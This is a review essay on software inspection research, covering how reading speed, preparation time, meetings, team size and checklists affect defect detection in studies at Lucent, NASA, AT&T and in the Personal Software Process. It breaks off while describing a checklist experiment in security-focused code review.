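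Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because a higher page count raises the reading rate and lowers the defect density. Suppose two design documents describe the same component, one in 10 dense pages and the other in 40 pages with large diagrams, and a team would find the same 5 defects in an hour with either. It would read the short version at 10 pages an hour and find 0.5 defects per page, and the long version at 40 pages an hour and find 0.125. A chart of the two would show density falling as speed rises, although the team did the same work. Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999), in *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, advise caution about an earlier analysis of code inspections because it used size on both sides of the equation.

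An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly giving readers either one hour or three with a document. In working organisations, reviewers and their deadlines set the pace, so analysts have to adjust statistically for other differences.

### Preparation time at Lucent

Laitenberger and colleagues studied this using reviews at the telecommunications equipment maker Lucent, whose optical networking centre in Nuremberg spent 12 to 18 percent of its development effort on reviews. They had records of 145 specification reviews, 94 design reviews and 101 code reviews. The reviewers were experienced and followed no particular reading technique. They prepared alone, then met to log defects.

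The analysis starts from a causal diagram with three quantities: the size of the document, the total hours all reviewers spent preparing, and the number of defects they reported. In the diagram, size affects preparation, since a long document takes longer to read and tends to attract more reviewers. Preparation affects the number of defects reported, and so does size directly, because a long document has more places for mistakes. Path analysis assumes these effects exist and uses regression to estimate how strong each would be if the diagram were right.

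Laitenberger and colleagues expected diminishing returns, so they used a curve instead of a straight line:

defects = α × hours^β, with β between 0 and 1

If α is 4 and β is one half, one hour of preparation yields 4 defects, four hours yield 8 and sixteen hours yield 16. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the curve into a straight line, which ordinary regression can fit. The published coefficients are standardised, so each gives the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one cause rises by one standard deviation and the other stays the same.

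| Effect | Specifications | Designs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size on preparation | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Preparation on defects | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Size on defects, directly | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.13 (not significant) |
| Size on defects, in total | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The last row adds the effect that size has through preparation to its direct effect. For specifications, the total is 0.17 × 0.77 + 0.11 = 0.24. Preparation had a larger effect than size for all three kinds of document, though the difference was negligible for designs.

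The second row bears on reading speed because it holds document size constant. If two teams review 24-page specifications, one with three hours of preparation and the other with six, the second has spent twice as long per page. But these hours are totals for the whole team, so the second team may have had twice as many people reading at the same speed. When Laitenberger and colleagues repeated the calculation with preparation hours per reviewer, the coefficients were still 0.70, 0.64 and 0.52. They nevertheless said they could not tell whether extra reviewers or extra time per reviewer produced the effect.

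The reviewers read fairly fast. Most reviews had three reviewers, who usually spent a combined two to eight hours preparing, and the median specification had 24 pages. At those figures, each person read somewhere between 9 and 36 pages an hour. The Lucent data therefore provide little evidence about reading at Gilb's two pages an hour.

Laitenberger and colleagues also reported a ceiling effect in every relationship, where beyond some point extra preparation brings few extra defects. They suggested that reviewers get tired, that deadlines cut preparation short, and that the defects left until late are harder to find. All of this is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "ceiling" implies. The curve they fitted rises indefinitely at a slowing rate, so it cannot show a point where the returns stop. The standardised coefficients don't give the value of β either, because they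 depend on how widely hours and defects varied across the reviews. A coefficient of 0.77 is compatible with a β above 1.

### Why a good fit leaves the direction open

In path analysis, the analyst chooses the direction of each arrow. Laitenberger and colleagues acknowledged that a good fit doesn't prove a model, because another might fit as well or better. Their diagram can reproduce any correlations exactly, because its three arrows provide one coefficient for each of the three correlations between its quantities. The data could have shown that an arrow was weak or negative, but not that it pointed the wrong way.

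Causation could also run the other way, with reviewers who find more defects taking longer because they have more to write down. If the arrow between preparation and defects in the diagram is reversed, the correlations implied by the published coefficients give an effect of defects on preparation of about 0.79 for specifications, 0.55 for designs and 0.56 for code. These values are almost the same as the original ones, and the reversed diagram fits equally well. For specifications, the direct effect of size on preparation falls from 0.17 to about zero, which would mean that long specifications take longer to prepare for only because they contain more defects.

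In 1997, Porter and colleagues asked for measurements of the effect of preparation time on defects and of defects on preparation time. Laitenberger and colleagues cited the request, but their diagram allows only the first effect. I think both occur. Noting a defect takes a few minutes at most, so a dozen defects shared among three people would not account for most of a six-hour preparation. However, checking whether each suspicion is a real defect could take much longer.

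The diagram also omits anything that might raise both preparation and defects. Laitenberger and colleagues suggested that some of their unexplained variation came from mixing new and modified documents. A new document probably contains more defects than one that has already been reviewed, and reviewers probably spend longer on it. If so, part of the 0.77 comes from whether the document was new or modified.

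### Programmers who reviewed their own programs

The Lucent records give the number of defects found but not the share of all defects present. Researchers can estimate that share, on a small scale, from the records of the Personal Software Process, a training course in which programmers write ten small programs and review their own designs and code. The programmers record their time and every defect they find, including those that turn up later when they compile and test.

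Paulk (2005), in *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality*, used these records to relate the share of defects a review caught to the time spent reviewing per thousand lines, the size of the program, the time spent writing it, and the programmer's ability, which he measured by the quality of their first three programs. In every data set he tried, slower reviews caught a larger share of defects. Each additional hour per thousand lines was associated with a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points in design reviews and 2 to 4 in code reviews.

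A programmer who slows from 400 to 200 lines an hour spends an extra 2.5 hours per thousand lines, which by these estimates means a gain of roughly 5 to 10 points. The course recommended a rate of 200 lines an hour or less. Paulk also compared the average results on either side of that limit, this time without correcting for ability:

| Reviews | Share found above 200 lines an hour | Share found at 200 or below |
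|---|---|---|
| Designs, programs in C | 48% | 67% |
| Designs, programs in C++ | 50% | 57% (not significant) |
| Code, programs in C | 42% | 52% |
| Code, programs in C++ | 44% | 53% |

Individual reviews vary widely around these averages. The four factors together explained only 2 to 5 percent of the variation between design reviews and 8 to 10 percent between code reviews. Paulk attributed this to differences between individuals. Chance must also play a part, since a small program may contain only one or two defects, and many of the code reviews found either none of them or all. The review rate can therefore have a real effect on average, but a manager can learn almost nothing from it about whether a particular review was good. Paulk found no clear rate at which performance improved, and suggested setting the rate for each person or by weighing the costs.

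Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs from the same course, one of 371 and one of 246. They used ordinary regression and also mixed models, which can allow for several programs coming from the same person. Review rate still affected the share of defects removed after they accounted for the developer's ability and other parts of the process. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found nearly two thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. The two works study the same course and probably much the same records, so the article is best read as a more careful analysis of the same body of evidence.

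This is better evidence than a chart of speed against density, because using the share of defects found removes most of the advantage that slow reviews gain from bad programs. If one program has 4 defects and another has 20, and the programmer finds half of each, the second review takes longer but both score 50 percent. Some of the recording problem remains, because a programmer who happens to find 15 of the 20 will spend longer writing them down, or fixing them, than one who finds 5. The control for ability is also imperfect. Someone who writes clean programs isn't necessarily good at spotting mistakes, and the quality of the first three programs doesn't show how tired or keen the person was during the eighth.

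The more serious limit is that these programmers were checking their own work. An author knows what the program is supposed to do and can start looking for slips at once, while a colleague has to understand it first. But an author who misunderstood the task will probably misunderstand it again during the review, however slowly it goes. So 200 lines an hour is a reasonable result for programmers checking small programs they have just written, but it may be too fast or too slow for someone reading a colleague's 50-page specification.

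Paulk's own thesis contains a contrary case from industry. He examined 162 code inspections on a long-running maintenance project for software that had to be highly reliable, at an organisation that had reached the top level of a standard scale of process maturity. The recommended limit was 250 lines an hour. Inspections that exceeded it found 72 percent of the defects on average, compared with 61 percent for those that kept to it. With a p-value of 0.098, the difference could easily be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit from going slowly. Paulk thought that the project had so many other quality controls that a weakness in one made little difference. That would explain why hurried inspections did no lasting harm, but it doesn't obviously explain why they found as large a share of the defects. Perhaps experienced inspectors went quickly through code that was easy to check.

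### NASA's records before and after 1995

The inspections in NASA's records are more like those described so far, in which a team meets to go through someone else's document. Shull and Seaman gathered data on 2,529 inspections from 81 projects at five NASA centres and compared those that kept to the agency's recommended page rates with those that did not. They calculated the rate as pages divided by meeting length. The data needed to compare rate and defects were available for 627 inspections.

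| | Within the guideline | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects, 1994 and earlier | 15.6 (115 inspections) | 7.4 (355 inspections) |
| Average defects, 1995 and later | 4.4 (23 inspections) | 4.1 (134 inspections) |
| Average defects, all years | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| Average person-hours, all years | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Defects per person-hour, all years | 1.08 | 1.75 |

In the older records, inspections that kept to the guideline found twice as many defects as those that didn't, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001). In the newer records, the two averages were nearly the same (p = 0.5). Only 23 of the newer inspections kept to the guideline, so a moderate benefit can't be ruled out, but there is little evidence of one.

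The newer result also depends on how the centres recorded time. In an earlier analysis, Shull and Seaman found that the page-rate guideline worked for both periods. They later discovered that some centres had reported the length of a meeting multiplied by the number of people in it. When they divided those figures by the number of participants, the apparent benefit in the newer inspections disappeared.

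Meeting length includes time spent on defects, so the comparison is open to the same distortion as in the example of the two 10-page documents. Results for NASA's two-hour meeting limit show how strong that distortion may be. Inspections that exceeded the limit found 23.6 defects on average, against 7.1 for those that kept to it. It is likelier that teams with a long list of defects needed more time to get through it than that longer meetings led teams to find more. However, only 36 inspections exceeded the limit, and some of those may have combined several meetings. Page rate is calculated from the same meeting length, so a link between slow rates and more defects is doubtful for the same reason.

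However, recording time can't be the whole explanation. If it were, the slower inspections should have found more defects per hour, as in the example, where the team found 1.7 an hour in the good document and 5 an hour in the bad one. At NASA the slower inspections found fewer defects per person-hour, 1.08 against 1.75 for the faster ones, which is what diminishing returns would produce. This comparison is imperfect because person-hours include preparation and depend on team size, and the slower inspections may have had larger teams.

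The severity of the defects found gives some further support to the guideline. Among the 190 inspections with severity and page rate on record, those within the guideline found significantly more major defects (p = 0.001), but the difference in minor defects was not significant (p = 0.12). If inspectors slowed down mainly to write up defects, I would expect at least as strong an effect for minor defects, which are usually more numerous.

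If the slower pace did cause the difference, each additional defect took about 1.4 extra person-hours to find. This figure, the extra hours divided by the extra defects, is rough because the two averages cover slightly different sets of inspections. It is more than the average time per defect in the faster inspections, but well below the 6 hours that Briand and colleagues took as typical for finding and fixing a defect in testing. So if the additional defects are real and worth fixing, the lower yield per hour is not a reason to avoid reading slowly.

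Later studies of such records have given the guidelines less support. Shull, Seaman and Diep (2012), in *Analyzing inspection data for heuristic effectiveness*, studied the planning rules of a government organisation that builds complex and critical software, almost certainly NASA. For most of the rules, they found no significant difference in effectiveness or efficiency between inspections that followed them and inspections that did not. They also found that teams were following the rules less over time. *Evaluating Heuristics for Planning Effective and Efficient Inspections*, an analysis of NASA's data, supports raising the recommended page rate. It concludes that planners may have to choose between finding more defects and spending less effort on each, because a good compromise may not exist.

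### How much a slower pace probably helps

At extreme speeds, reading faster clearly causes readers to miss defects, because nobody can check a sentence they had no time to read. At the speeds people ordinarily choose, I think slower reading probably finds more, but by less than the raw correlations suggest. The best support comes from research on the Personal Software Process, which measures the share of defects found and makes some allowance for ability. The estimated gain from halving the speed from 400 lines an hour is 5 to 10 percentage points, which may still be too high because time spent recording defects and conscientious programmers both inflate it. Skilled programmers who read quickly would lower the estimate, and we can't tell from these records which influence is stronger.

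The case for slower reading is weaker for teams reading other people's documents. The Lucent coefficients are large, but they would be nearly as large if the causation ran the other way, with defects lengthening preparation. NASA's older inspections favour the guideline, its newer ones don't, and the 162 inspections on the maintenance project slightly favour faster reading. I would be surprised if a team that slowed from 30 pages an hour to 10 gained nothing, and equally surprised if it doubled its yield, as NASA's older averages suggest if taken literally.

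## Meetings, team size and readers who work alone

A team with extra hours can let its readers slow down, or it can bring in another reader. The case for another reader starts from simple arithmetic. If each reader has probability p of finding a given defect, and the readers work independently, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

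1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reader independently has a probability p = 0.4 of finding any given defect, one reader finds 40 percent of the defects on average, two find 64 percent, three find 78 percent and four find 87 percent. Each additional reader can add only the defects that the others missed, so the second adds 24 percentage points and the fourth only 9.

Real documents give lower totals because some defects are much harder to see than others. Suppose that half the defects have a p of 0.7 and the other half a p of 0.1. A single reader still finds 40 percent, but extra readers now help much less:

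| Readers | If every defect has p = 0.4 | Easy half (p = 0.7) | Hard half (p = 0.1) | Easy and hard together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 91% | 19% | 55% |
| 3 | 78% | 97% | 27% | 62% |
| 4 | 87% | 99% | 34% | 67% |

Four readers find almost all the easy defects, and each additional reader finds only a tenth of the remaining hard ones. It would take thirteen readers to find the 87 percent of defects that the simple calculation gives for four.

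Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, use a more general formula that gives each reader a separate probability of finding a defect and multiplies their chances of missing it. With this formula, they show that the benefit of a larger team depends on the readers' skill. Going from two readers to four raises the share of defects found from 19 to 34 percent if each reader finds a tenth of them, but only from 99 to 99.99 percent if each finds nine tenths.

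The same formula shows why it helps if readers have different strengths. Suppose one reader finds interface defects with probability 0.7 and calculation defects with probability 0.1, and a second reader has the opposite strengths. On a document with equal numbers of each defect, each reader finds 40 percent alone. Together they find 73 percent, compared with 55 percent for two readers with the same strengths.

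### What a meeting adds and loses

Everything so far describes a nominal team, whose members never meet. A meeting can add defects to the team's list or leave some out. A meeting gain is a defect that somebody first notices in the meeting. A meeting loss is a defect that a reader found alone but the team did not record, perhaps because the others talked the reader out of it or the reader forgot to raise it. If three readers bring 12 different defects, lose 2 and notice 1 more, the team records 11. The meeting gain is 1 of those 11, or 9 percent, but the team would have recorded 12 by combining the three lists without meeting.

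Votta (1993), in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?*, tested Fagan's view that most defects came to light in the meeting. He studied design inspections at AT&T and found that people had discovered nearly all the defects before they met. Three later accounts, all co-written by Votta, agree on that result but differ on the number of inspections. A review by Porter and colleagues describes 13 and says that dropping the meetings would have lost 5 percent of the defects. *An Experiment to Assess Cost-Benefits of Inspection Meetings and their Alternatives* (McCarthy, Porter and colleagues, 1995 draft) describes 20, with an average gain from meetings of about 5 percent. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) describes 50, also with a gain of about 5 percent.

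Another account, of a 1991 talk by Votta, puts the gain from meetings at 8 percent. IfSQ's *Developers find the majority of defects when preparing for code reviews*, a short summary for practitioners, gives about 10 percent for 13 reviews at AT&T. That may be a mix-up with Eick and colleagues, who according to Boodoo and colleagues also found 10 percent of defects in the meeting. The accounts don't explain why their counts of inspections differ. Votta may have kept collecting data, or used only some of the inspections for part of his analysis. Either way, the gain was small, and Boodoo and colleagues report that losses cancelled it out and that the meetings added about 30 percent to the calendar time.

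Votta's result does not hold everywhere. When Porter and colleagues recorded 130 meetings about code at Lucent, 30 percent of the defects were meeting gains. To explain the difference, they suggested that designers may prepare more thoroughly, since a design defect does more damage, and that design teams are larger and so find more before they meet.

McCarthy and colleagues found another explanation for high meeting gains when they asked AT&T developers how they worked. Some looked for defects alone and used the meeting to report them, as in Gilb's method, while others followed Fagan and searched mainly in the meeting. High gains were associated with particular developers, whichever team they were on. A high gain rate may therefore mean only that people left the searching until the meeting.

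Even a true gain may not come from working together. McCarthy and colleagues reviewed an observer's notes from the code inspections. The notes were good enough in 40 percent of the inspections, and in those, only 30 percent of the gains followed a visible group discussion. An earlier remark may have contributed to some of the other 70 percent, but people also notice more when they look at the same pages a second time, which they can do without a meeting.

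### A meeting against a second reading

McCarthy and colleagues tested that possibility in the spring of 1995 with 21 graduate students at the University of Maryland, in teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam plant (24 pages, 42 known defects) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known defects). All the defects had arisen naturally. Every inspection had two phases of up to two and a half hours, and teams used two of three methods:

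- Read alone to understand the document, taking no notes, then meet to find defects. This is roughly Fagan's method.
- Read alone to find defects, then meet to collect them and look for more. This is closer to Gilb's.
- Read alone to find defects, then read alone again, with no meeting.

One team dropped out of the second round because of illness, which left 13 results. The table gives the average share of known defects that the teams found.

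| Method | Water-level specification | Cruise-control specification |
|---|---|---|
| Read to understand, then meet | 38% (1 team) | 15% (4 teams) |
| Read to find defects, then meet | 29% (1 team) | 23% (2 teams) |
| Read to find defects twice, no meeting | 47% (4 teams) | 42% (1 team) |

McCarthy and colleagues report overall averages of 46 percent for reading alone twice without a meeting, 23 percent for Gilb's method and 19 percent for Fagan's. These averages exaggerate the gap because teams did better on the water-level specification with every method, and that specification supplied four of the five results without a meeting but only one of the five for Fagan's method. If both specifications count equally, the averages become 45, 26 and 27 percent. Reading alone twice still has a much higher average, but Fagan's and Gilb's methods are nearly equal. All of these numbers are uncertain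 because half the cells in the table contain a single team, and McCarthy and colleagues called for more data.

The difference probably arises because only one person can talk at a time. Three people who spend two and a half hours in a meeting go through the document once, at the speed of whoever is paraphrasing it. If they spend the same time reading alone, they do seven and a half hours of separate searching. Psychologists have also found that people in groups hold back ideas for fear of looking foolish and make less effort when others might do the work.

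Porter ran the experiment again in 1996 with 27 professional developers. Over both runs, the method without meetings found more defects, and its whole advantage came from the second phase. He found no convincing evidence that meetings were better at catching particular defects.

Johnson and Tjahjono independently reached a compatible result in *Does Every Inspection Really Need a Meeting?* (1998). As Boodoo and colleagues describe it, undergraduates searched for defects either in groups that met or alone, with their findings pooled afterwards. The groups that met did not demonstrably find more defects and took more hours, both in total and per defect, but they reported fewer false alarms. Porter and Johnson then compared the two experiments and concluded that their results agreed on every hypothesis that both had tested, despite different participants and tasks. Porter also worked on a case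 study of about 3,000 industrial inspections, in which those without meetings performed as well as those with them.

Biffl and Halling measured gains and losses more directly in *Investigating the influence of software inspection process parameters on inspection meeting performance*. They had 31 teams inspect a requirements document, and compared each team's pooled defects after individual preparation with the list it reported after meeting. The pooled lists were significantly better for every class of defect severity, so the teams spent additional hours meeting and ended up with fewer defects. Teams that put more effort into the meeting had larger gains, so some of the meetings may have been too short for people to find anything new. In an earlier experiment on reading methods by Porter, Votta and Basili, losses had only offset gains.

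Biffl and Halling also confirmed that a meeting is less likely to lose a defect if several readers found it beforehand. In the example with easy and hard defects, a team of four finds 34 percent of the hard ones, and 85 percent of those are on only one reader's list. For the easy defects the figure is 8 percent. A meeting that tends to drop defects found by only one reader will therefore lose mostly hard ones, which are the defects the team added readers to catch.

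### Other reasons to meet

Defenders of meetings can accept all of this and still argue that meetings remove false alarms, let the team decide what to do about the document, mark a clear milestone for the project and teach newcomers how experienced colleagues read. Johnson and Tjahjono thought that meetings improved their participants' inspection skills and gave them more confidence in the outcome. They suggested that an organisation new to inspection should begin with meetings and drop them once people know the method. Eick and colleagues observed that inspectors prepare more thoroughly when they know they will have to meet, an effect that a laboratory experiment with fixed hours would miss.

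Meetings remove some false alarms, but not all of them. In the Lucent experiment, about half of the issues that reviewers noted in preparation were false alarms, and only 13 percent were true defects, meaning that they led to a change in how the program worked. Most of the others concerned style. The meetings threw out 26 percent of the issues, but 22 percent of those they recorded were still false alarms. The experiment can't show how many good findings the meetings threw out, because Porter and colleagues counted an issue as a true defect only if the author fixed it, and an author doesn't fix an issue that the meeting has dismissed. The researchers assumed that such losses were small.

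Removing false alarms is rarely enough reason to hold a meeting. A two-hour meeting of four reviewers and the author takes ten person-hours. If the author could dismiss a false alarm alone in ten minutes, the meeting would have to remove 60 of them to save as much time as it takes.

Votta proposed a cheaper way to talk findings over, which he called a deposition. The author and the moderator see each reader separately, for as long as that reader's findings require. In his model, as Porter and colleagues set it out, each deposition occupies three people. It takes ten minutes to start and stop, plus a fraction of the two hours that a full meeting would last, equal to the fraction of the defects that the reader found:

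person-hours = 3 × k × (10 minutes) + 3 × (2 hours) × (sum of the fractions found)

With four readers who each found 30 percent of the defects, this gives 2 + 7.2 = 9.2 person-hours. A two-hour meeting of the same four with the author, a moderator and a recorder takes 14 person-hours. According to the model, depositions take less effort than a meeting with fewer than 20 readers and the same effort with 20. Depositions also don't require finding a time when seven people are free. Their weakness is that the author has a large say in whether complaints about the author's own work are valid, and only the moderator is there to object.

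### One, two or four reviewers at Lucent

The Lucent experiment is unusual because Porter and colleagues assigned team sizes at random on a commercial project. From June 1994 to December 1995, developers there wrote more than 55,000 new lines of code for a compiler used by the people who programmed the company's telephone switch. When a piece of code was ready, usually about 300 lines, Harvey Siy, a doctoral student attached to the project, chose its treatment and reviewers at random. The main pool of reviewers was 11 experienced developers. Siy attended 125 of the 130 meetings and kept the records.

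Each piece of code was inspected once or twice by a team of one, two or four reviewers, not counting the author. A second inspection used different reviewers. For some of the code inspected twice, the author had to repair the defects found by the first team before the second inspection began, and for the rest the author was not allowed to. Four-person teams inspected only once, because two such inspections would have cost too much. In total there were 88 inspections under seven treatments.

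In their summary, Porter and colleagues said that the treatments did not significantly affect detection, but that certain combinations greatly increased delay. Their detailed results are more mixed. Lone reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines than teams of two or four, so the project stopped using single-reviewer inspections early in 1995. Most of the single-reviewer inspections probably took place in the first months, when inspections of every kind were finding more defects than later, which makes the shortfall more convincing.

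Teams of two and four did equally well, but the teams of four used significantly more hours. Splitting four reviewers into two pairs, or a pair into two single reviewers, made no difference. Repairing defects between the two teams' inspections made no difference either.

The median time from the author's request to the end of the meeting was about 10 working days for every treatment except one. The median was 20 days when pairs of reviewers held two inspections with repairs in between. Only four inspections used that treatment before the project stopped it. Some authors complained that it disrupted their schedules, because they normally saved repairs for slack periods. Bringing four reviewers together took no longer than bringing two together, contrary to what Porter and colleagues had expected.

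Teams of two and four reviewers performed equally well, which is hard to explain. Individual reviewers found as many defects in the larger teams as in the smaller ones, and the median overlap between their lists was zero, so four people should have brought almost twice as many defects to the meeting as two. The four-person meetings rejected a larger share of the issues, and Porter and colleagues suspected that some of those were true defects. Boodoo and colleagues answer that about 80 percent of the issues from preparation were not true defects, so larger teams may have been better at removing false alarms.

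Chance is another possible explanation. At the typical density of 12 defects per thousand lines, an inspection of 300 lines turned up about four true defects. With so few, two reviewers' lists will often have nothing in common even if both reviewers are quite good. The comparison was also between 13 inspections by four reviewers and 26 by two. With samples that small, a true difference of a third could easily have gone undetected even if the counts varied only by chance. Some pieces of code were also much worse than others, which made a difference harder to detect.

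Boodoo and colleagues argue more generally that an experiment that finds no difference between two and four readers may be too small, since every reader with some chance of finding a defect raises the expected total. They simulated experiments with teams of two and four whose skills matched those of their own inspectors. Experiments with five teams of each size detected the difference 58 percent of the time, and experiments with ten teams of each size detected it 96 percent of the time. Their simulation had no meetings, however. If meetings of four lose more defects than meetings of two, the reported totals could be equal however many teams took part.

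Porter and colleagues concluded that organisations could save effort by cutting their teams from four to two, and that better ways of reading promised more than further reorganisation. A later analysis by Porter, Siy and colleagues supports the second conclusion, since the people and the code explained much more of the variation in defects found than the structure of the inspection did. The first conclusion has weaker support because it rests on finding no clear difference between team sizes in one project at one company, and a larger experiment might have found one.

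### How many readers are worth their time

Published advice on team size ranges from 2 to 12 people, partly because of different ideas about what a team should maximise. Finding as many defects as possible would take an infinitely large team, while a very small team often finds the most defects per hour because its members duplicate little work. Boodoo and colleagues instead chose the team size that saves the largest share of the later cost of finding defects.

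Boodoo and colleagues asked 16 professional programmers to inspect an 18-page design for a shop's sales system, drawn in UML, a standard notation for software diagrams. The design contained 19 known defects. Each programmer worked alone with a checklist. The researchers then combined the individual results into every possible team of 2 to 15 people, including 120 pairs. They calculated the saving for a range of later costs, with no meeting and with meetings of one to two hours.

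They found that the best team size increased with the time needed to find defects later and decreased with the length of meetings. When finding a defect later took at least 13 times as long as it took one inspector, the best team had 15 members, the largest size they simulated. They described two-person teams as far from optimal, even under modest assumptions about how long later detection takes.

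The pooling formula shows how such large teams can make sense. The example is a document with 10 easy and 10 hard defects, with the same probabilities as before. Each reader needs two hours to read it. Another reader is worth adding as long as finding the extra defects saves more hours than that reader spends. The last column adds an hour per reader for a meeting, which is assumed to neither gain nor lose defects.

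| Hours lost later for each missed defect | Best team with no meeting | Best team with a one-hour meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 16 | 12 |

In the middle row, with no meeting, the total comes to about 37 hours with nine readers, 41 with four and 49 with two, counting both reading and later losses. Most of the saving comes from the first few readers, so a manager who can find only four people loses little by falling short of the optimum size.

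The programmers in Boodoo and colleagues' study had never taken part in an inspection. Less skilled readers leave more defects for the next reader to find, so the best team size would probably be smaller for experienced inspectors. Reading speed also affects it. In inspections at Bull HN, Weller found that four-person teams were twice as effective as three-person teams, but that three people who prepared slowly seemed to do as well as four who hurried.

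## What checklists do for a reader

An organisation that can't spare more readers or hours can still change the instructions it gives its readers. The most familiar aid is a checklist, which Fagan recommended in 1976 and Gilb and Graham recommended in their 1993 book.

### Building the list

In IBM's manual, the checklist questions come from the organisation's own inspection records. The moderator gives every defect a two-letter code for its type, such as LO for logic, and the checklist questions carry the same codes. An inspection coordinator counts the defects of each type and uses the counts to update the checklists. In the manual's sample analysis of 348 errors from code inspections, 26 percent were logic errors, 22 percent were design errors and 15 percent were errors in the prologue, the comments that introduce a program. IBM printed sample checklists from its operating-system work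 but expected every organisation to write its own.

Fagan also grouped questions by the kind of mistake they might reveal. His sample list for the logic of a design has fourteen questions about what may be missing, four about what may be wrong and one about what may be unnecessary. The emphasis on missing things makes sense because an omission leaves nothing on the page for a reader to notice. Most of the logic errors that inspectors found in the Aetna program were omissions.

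Inspection records can be a poor guide to what belongs on a checklist because they omit the defects that inspectors missed. Suppose inspectors recorded 40 logic errors and 2 timing errors last year, and testers later found another 5 logic errors and 20 timing errors. Logic errors are more common in the inspection records, but inspectors caught 40 of the 45 logic errors and only 2 of the 22 timing errors, so questions about timing would help them more. The coordinator can correct for this by also counting the defects that testers and users report.

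Some checklist questions test whether a document follows written rules. IBM's exit criteria require each statement in a finished detailed design to represent three to ten lines of code, and one checklist question is whether any process in the design needs more than ten instructions. A reader who answers yes has found a broken rule and doesn't have to argue with the author about taste.

These five questions come from IBM's lists for designs and code:

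| Question | What a reader must do to answer it |
|---|---|
| "Are all constants defined?" | List the constants and look for each definition |
| "Are all defaults checked explicitly; for example, blanks in an input stream?" | Find each input that has a default and look for the check |
| "After a linkage, should a return code be tested?" | Go to each call to another program and see whether anything tests the result |
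| "Are comments accurate and meaningful?" | Decide what "meaningful" requires, then compare every comment with the code |
| "Is the design correct and complete?" | Inspect the whole design |

The last question is no more specific than "find defects". A more useful version would be: "Next to each numbered requirement, write the number of the design statement that meets it. Which requirements have none?" A reader can answer that from the two documents, and a colleague can check the answer. It covers only completeness. For correctness, the checklist would need further questions, such as "Which statement handles an input that is missing, too long or out of range?" No set of such questions covers everything that "correct" might mean, but readers can tell when they have finished each one.

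Akinola and Osofisan (2009), in *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklistbased and Ad Hoc Code Reading Techniques*, give design rules for checklists, mostly taken from a survey by Laitenberger. A checklist should fit on one page, which means about 25 questions. Each question should be precise and make clear which quality it concerns and how to check it. IBM's checklist for COBOL programs has about sixty questions, and "Are comments accurate and meaningful?" appears twice.

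### How a list can help or fail

A checklist can remind readers of something they know but aren't thinking about. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes a reviewer who overlooked what a program wrote to its log, then went back to look after reaching a checklist question about it. A checklist can also standardise the basic checks a document gets, whoever reads it.

When several people read the same document with the same checklist, they will tend to find the same defects. This is a drawback because a team gains most from readers whose strengths differ.

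Long lists are hard to use as intended. Akinola and Osofisan point out that readers often don't know whether to go through the whole document once for each question, or to read it first and answer the questions afterwards. At IBM's preparation rate of 125 lines an hour, a reader has 144 minutes for a 300-line program. With sixty questions, that leaves 2.4 minutes for each, far too little to go through 300 lines again. The reader has to keep many questions in mind while reading or answer from memory, and researchers who see only the completed list can't tell which happened.

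Even a precise question doesn't help a reader who lacks the knowledge to answer it. The program in the experiment by Braz and colleagues protected passwords with MD5, a method of scrambling data that attackers have long been able to break. One reviewer with a checklist judged MD5 a good choice, not knowing how weak it was. Readers may also neglect kinds of defect that aren't on the list, especially if they stop after answering the last question.

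### Comparisons with ad hoc reading

The largest body of evidence comes from 308 inspections that engineers in industry carried out over three years. Hatton (2008) analyzed them in *Testing the value of checklists in code inspections* and found no statistical evidence that checklists significantly improved the inspections. On average, individuals found about 53 percent of the faults, but the number they found per unit of time varied by a factor of ten. With differences that large between people, a modest effect of the checklist would be hard to detect unless the same people worked both with and without one.

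Akinola and Osofisan compared two groups of ten final-year students at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria. Each student used a web tool that the researchers had built to inspect a 156-line Java matrix program containing 18 planted errors. The tool showed a checklist to only one group. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of errors found (43 percent without the checklist, 35 percent with it), the time taken or the number of false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan concluded that either method would do.

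Their own data don't support the first of these results. They divided each group into teams of one, two, three and four students, averaged the scores within each team, and compared the two groups using these four averages. The student in the one-person team therefore counted as much as the whole team of four. That student had the lowest score in the group without a checklist but tied for the highest in the checklist group, so the procedure narrowed the gap between the groups.

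The individual results look quite different:

| | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors found | 46% | 33% |
| Minutes spent | 59 | 42 |
| Errors found per hour | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| False alarms per student | 3.0 | 2.9 |

The students with the checklist found a smaller share of the errors. A t-test on the 20 individual scores gives a p-value of about 0.005, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The checklist group also stopped earlier, and both groups found errors at nearly the same hourly rate. Perhaps the students with a checklist felt finished once they had gone through the questions. It was the first inspection for all the students, and professionals might be less inclined to stop there.

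Other comparisons gave mixed results. Lanubile and Visaggio found no difference between teams using ad hoc and checklist reading on requirements documents, and Porter, Votta and Basili also found none. Braz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more issues and raised half as many false alarms.

### Checklists in modern code review

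Results from formal inspections may not apply to the small changes that programmers now review on screen without a meeting. Braz and colleagues tested checklists in this setting with 150 volunteers, most of them professional software engineers. Each reviewed a 160-line Java change that registered new website users. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code, which wrote users' unencrypted passwords to its error log and used MD5 to protect stored passwords.

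Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One received no special instructions. Another received a definition of a security vulnerability and a request to focus on security. The other two received the same request and a checklist adapted from one by OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on web security. The researchers cut OWASP's 78 items to 22 for one group, and to the 7 that applied to the change under review for the other.

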